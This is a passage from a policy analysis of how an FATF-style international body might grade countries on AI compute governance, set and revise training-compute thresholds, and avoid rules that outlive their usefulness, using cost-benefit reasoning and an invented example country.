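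Some tiers also require regulators to have taken action. A country can reach the top two tiers on the indicator for controlling deployment only if an authority has moved to suspend, withdraw or restrict an AI product since 2024. Five of the 24 countries are in those tiers. A country whose companies had given regulators no reason to intervene would get a B at best, however good its rules. FATF assessors can at least listen to a country's explanation for having few prosecutions.

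Unlike the FATF, the index gives credit for unfinished laws. A government that has only submitted an AI bill to parliament can get a B for its laws. Governments that cared about their tier would have a reason to announce legislation early, and some might never pass it.

A low tier carries no penalty. The World Internet Conference warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking and gives no country an overall score. It also credits governments for consulting the public and for reviewing their AI standards, either of which could lead to lighter rules. But if access to chips depended on a grade like this, governments would have the same incentive to add mechanisms as they now have to pass the laws the FATF wants.

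### Which countries it would grade

The FATF evaluates some 200 jurisdictions because criminals can move money almost anywhere, whereas training a frontier model still takes a very large data centre. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that most AI chips are in the United States. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A compute body could start with a handful of countries, so that the rest would not have to pay for a regulator they don't need.

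It would have trouble stopping there. Barnett adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and Heim and colleagues warn that AI work will move to places with less oversight unless many countries adopt the rules. A country with no large data centre might attract one because it has no rules. The body would need some commitment from such countries, but this could be as modest as reporting their chip imports and agreeing to a full evaluation if their stock passed a certain size.

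The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose would affect more countries, because even a country with a small AI industry would want a certificate if that industry sold abroad.

The number of countries involved also affects how easily the rules can change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty run by an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Few parties would have a say over changes, so that the treaty could adapt quickly. Two governments could drop a rule more easily than the FATF's plenary can, but they could also relax the rules for themselves and keep them for everyone else.

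### What failure would cost

A government has reason to adopt rules when their net cost at home, C − B, is less than p × L, the probability of punishment times the loss it would cause. Suppose Arvia, the invented country from earlier sections, has one data centre that runs on imported chips. Registering the chips and paying a few inspectors costs a net $2 million a year. If Arvia refuses, there is a 50% chance that exporters will stop selling it chips, which would cost its economy $100 million a year.

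The expected loss is $50 million, so Arvia adopts the rules. It would adopt them even if they cost 20 times as much. The body could therefore add many more requirements before Arvia had a reason to refuse, whether or not they made anyone safer.

In other ways, Arvia would be better off than under the FATF. An export ban, unlike banks' reaction to a grey-listing, is a decision by a few governments, which could set clear conditions for lifting it. They could also match the penalty to the failing, for example by withholding only the most advanced chips. If the grade depended mainly on a register that Arvia controlled, Arvia could bring p close to zero by complying, which countries can seldom do with the grey list.

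The threat would be weaker if Arvia could buy its chips elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an arrangement in which members agree on a list of countries that need a licence from an international authority to buy AI chips. If China stayed out and sold its own chips to countries on the list, L would shrink as those chips improved.

For a major AI power, p × L is small. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, so nobody can credibly threaten to cut the United States off. Washington has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, so a threat to withhold them would add less pressure on China than on a country that can still buy freely. An offer to resume sales might achieve more. C is also far larger for the United States and China than for Arvia, because it includes slower progress and the risk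 of exposing commercial or military secrets.

Such a country would accept oversight mainly to restrain its rival. Let R be the yearly value it places on the rival's compliance, and let q be the amount by which its own acceptance raises the probability of that compliance. It has reason to accept the rules when:

C − B < (p × L) + (q × R)

If the net cost is $20 billion a year, p × L is zero and R is $50 billion, q must be more than 0.4. Better ways of catching cheats would raise q, because a rival that expected to be caught would be more likely to comply. Barnett points to some precedent for this kind of bargain in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

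Rival powers that want to restrain each other also have a reason to limit new requirements. Each would like thorough inspections of the other and light ones for itself, but if the same rules apply to both, it has to accept whatever it demands of the other. Arvia doesn't have this bargaining power.

### How the standard would change

Two trends make it hard to keep a compute threshold in the right place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used to train frontier models has roughly quadrupled every year. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of three to 60 a year.

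The table starts with the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and uses the slowest of those estimates, a factor of three.

| Years from now | Threshold that keeps up with the largest models | Unchanged threshold | Threshold that tracks a fixed level of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
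| 2 | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

A body that wanted to supervise only the most advanced developers would raise its compute threshold every year, while one that wanted to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous ability would have to lower it. After two years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 144, so members who agreed on the starting figure could soon disagree about which way to move it. A fixed threshold would cover more developers each year, while increasingly capable models would fall below it.

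The right choice depends on whether society can adapt. If software companies can fix the flaws that one generation of models finds before the next generation becomes cheap, last year's frontier model may no longer need special oversight. But Scher and colleagues think AI is overwhelmingly likely to help produce at least one technology, perhaps a biological weapon, that is too hard to defend against. For such a danger, a model's age doesn't matter, and the threshold has to fall.

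Governments already disagree about where to set the compute threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's threshold with South Korea's, which is ten times higher. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. Korea applies its rules to a model above its threshold only if the model is also state of the art and meets a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is between the two thresholds, could therefore face extra duties in the EU and none of this kind in Korea.

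Any threshold will also look arbitrary when models on either side of it are compared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that thresholds often spare some companies the burden of compliance, but that most risks vary continuously. A model just below the threshold is almost as risky as one just above it, which is as good a reason to raise the threshold as to lower it. But if a model below the threshold caused harm, regulators could point to a victim, whereas the cost of supervising a harmless model above it would attract much less attention.

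### The case for expecting growth

The people who have thought hardest about falling thresholds want strict controls. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times the upper limit. The proposal would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility.

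If training becomes three times more efficient each year, the 16-chip limit has to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. It would be about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. At the top of Barnett's range, it would fall below one chip within the first year. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if these gains continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

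Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that makes training more efficient. This could stop the chip limit from falling, but it would extend oversight from machines to people. Officials would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

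Oversight might also have to cover the use of models after training. *Beyond Training* (2026), crediting Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways a developer can reach frontier abilities without crossing a training threshold. The developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model it already has, or let a model use more compute when it answers. A regulator who wanted to close these gaps would need rules about things the original threshold didn't cover.

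Rules on using models would affect far more people than rules on training them. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, it may also be impossible to prove to other countries that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they know exactly where the danger begins. A body that followed this advice would add rules on weak evidence and find it hard to decide when it was safe to remove them.

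The argument that an oversight body would keep rules after they stopped being useful is based on the FATF's record; neither Barnett nor Scher and colleagues predict this. The FATF has a group to study new threats but none to look for obsolete duties. A compute body that copied this structure would often hear about new loopholes but seldom about rules it could drop.

The technical part of the argument may overstate how fast thresholds must fall. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test more efficient methods, so limits on compute may slow the progress that undermines those limits. How much the threshold has to fall also depends on the body's aim. Barnett says comprehensive monitoring may matter less to governments that rely on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. A body whose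 only job was to grade regulators could probably also tolerate a less exact threshold.

Governments have so far shown little interest in tightening compute thresholds. The United States revoked its reporting rule, Korea set a higher threshold than the EU, and researchers have urged the EU to raise its threshold. This is evidence that oversight does not expand automatically, but it covers only a few years, in which no AI disaster has forced governments to respond. The FATF responded to the September 2001 attacks by adding rules on terrorist financing within weeks.

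### The case for expecting weak enforcement

Others expect too little pressure. Schwab and colleagues summarise Anton Leicht's argument that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and would struggle politically to enforce it against frontier developers. Leicht also thinks no international agreement can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. Schwab and colleagues report a similar argument from Chatham House, a British think tank. Chatham House expects serious coordination to become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, because private companies hold the information about what models can do and rivalry between governments rules out binding commitments.

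The survey by Schwab and colleagues supports part of this. They searched for rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have some influence over the technology but no frontier developer. By the end of July 2026, ten had no binding provision in force. That count slightly exaggerates the gap because it includes France and Germany, which had passed none of their own but are subject to the EU's. The EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of the 85 binding provisions. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that test AI had the power to act on their findings.

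These governments have reason to go easy on AI companies. They depend on foreign companies' models, which they cannot license or tax. Many also want data centres and the jobs that come with them. If one country demands expensive checks, a company can build in another. A body that depends on national regulators to report problems may therefore hear about very few.

The United States and China have not moved towards outside inspection either. The recent American measures that the World Internet Conference lists are guidance for federal agencies and an initiative on standards for AI agents. China has binding rules on generative AI services and on labelling the content they produce. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Its stated purposes include making AI development beneficial, safe and fair.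 A conference held at the same time called for technical monitoring and early warning of risks, but neither amounts to letting foreign assessors into Chinese data centres.

Governments can put pressure on companies without binding law, however. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there treat a ministry's guidance as an order, partly because they want government contracts. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence, although the guidance is not formally binding. The survey also left out the United States and China, and it recorded what rules require but not whether anyone follows them.

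Rules could also grow while enforcement stays weak. The FATF's standards have expanded for decades, while most countries have received poor grades for effectiveness. A compute body might likewise get its members to pass more laws without getting them to control much training. Both predictions would then be right about different countries, because the extra work would fall mainly on countries like Arvia, which need imported chips, while the countries that train the most powerful models could refuse it.

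### The case that design decides

Some researchers treat the reach of compute rules as something governments can choose. Belfield proposes a rising threshold, and Heim and colleagues focus on a few large cloud customers. Both approaches assume that governments can build limits into the system at the start.

The FATF and the IAEA offer some evidence on why some institutions only add rules while others also remove them, though neither proposal sets out a general theory. The FATF's humanitarian exemption shows that peer review can reward restraint if restraint is part of the standard. The IAEA's lighter inspections suggest that a body is more likely to drop a check if it pays for the check itself.

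A compute body could copy both features. It could pay for inspections from its own budget, which would give its managers a reason to ask whether each one was useful. It could also make fewer visits to countries that had kept an accurate chip register for several years. But an inspectorate short of money might also drop checks worth keeping, which would be a safety risk.

The weakness of this position is that governments would have to agree on the design, and they would negotiate it with the same interests they would later bring to the reviews. A major power might want a narrow scope for itself and a broad one for others. Members could also rewrite a careful design after an accident, when few of them would want to defend limits on oversight. Design can make bad rules easier to remove, but this helps only if someone wants to remove them.

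### What the remedies would cost in safety

Writing the body's scope into a treaty would do the most to prevent gradual expansion. For example, members could agree that the body may examine only training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and they would need a new treaty to go further. But the limit would protect less each year, because developers would need less compute to train equally capable models. After two years, they could stay within the limit and train models that would once have needed nine times as much compute on the slowest estimate of progress, or 3,600 times as much on the fastest.

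*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to pause AI development, argues for this reason that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission do so without full parliamentary approval. A treaty could fix the kinds of activity the body may oversee and let the body change the thresholds. Members would then know that the body could not extend a rule about large training runs to home computers, but they would need a new agreement if home computers became dangerous.

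Raising the threshold would release older and smaller models from oversight. If the threshold quadrupled every year and training became three times more efficient every year, after two years it would exempt models that would originally have needed up to 144 times the old limit. That is reckless if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability. The white paper suggests using tests of models to adjust the threshold, which would give the body evidence for moving it in either direction. But the tests can miss unknown risks, and Belfield notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it.

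If each requirement expired after five years unless members renewed it, those who wanted to keep it would have to review it and explain what it had achieved. But in a body that worked by consensus, one government could end a useful rule by refusing to renew it. A short lapse could do lasting harm if a developer used it to train a dangerous model, because nobody could later verify that the model was gone.

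Scher and colleagues prefer to end restrictions when conditions are met rather than on set dates. For example, the restrictions would end once researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and governments had strong controls on misuse. This keeps restrictions from lapsing by accident, but members could argue indefinitely about whether they had met the conditions. As a compromise, paperwork and reporting duties could expire automatically, while limits on the most dangerous training would end only if a majority voted to end them.

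Assessors could also mark countries down for excessive rules, as the FATF already does for rules on charities. A compute body might give a lower grade to a government that made universities register a few ordinary chips or demanded the same report from several agencies. It could deduct more marks for heavier burdens. But a government that spotted a new risk before its neighbours could lose marks for acting on it. Assessors could exempt stricter rules for a year or two if the government published its reasons, but some governments would still wait for others to go first.

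Before adopting a rule, the body could address the FATF's most basic omission by publishing a simple cost estimate that covers how many companies the rule would affect, how much staff time it would take and how long it might delay a project. The benefits would be much harder to estimate. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and might prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of that disaster by 0.05 percentage points, but nobody can measure a change that small. Members might then reject a good rule because its benefits were much less certain than its costs. They could reduce this bias by publishing the break-even figure and asking whether the rule would plausibly lower the risk that much.

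An equal standard of justification would require the same kind of evidence for adding a rule as for removing one. Assessors applying it to the United States would have questioned the original company-ownership rule as well as the exemption from it. A government proposing to start or stop licensing smaller data centres would have to show what risk they posed and whether a lighter rule would be enough.

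However, acting too late is harder to correct than regulating unnecessarily. If licensing data centres proves unnecessary, the body can stop and the owners will have lost some money, but if someone trains a catastrophic model while the body waits for proof, the harm may be irreversible. Barnett warns that nobody currently knows how to recognise a point of no return before passing it. The body could therefore adopt urgent rules on thin evidence for a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, and require the full case before extending them. Governments would still have to resist renewing every emergency rule out of caution, and the body would need staff assigned to test whether the emergency had passed.
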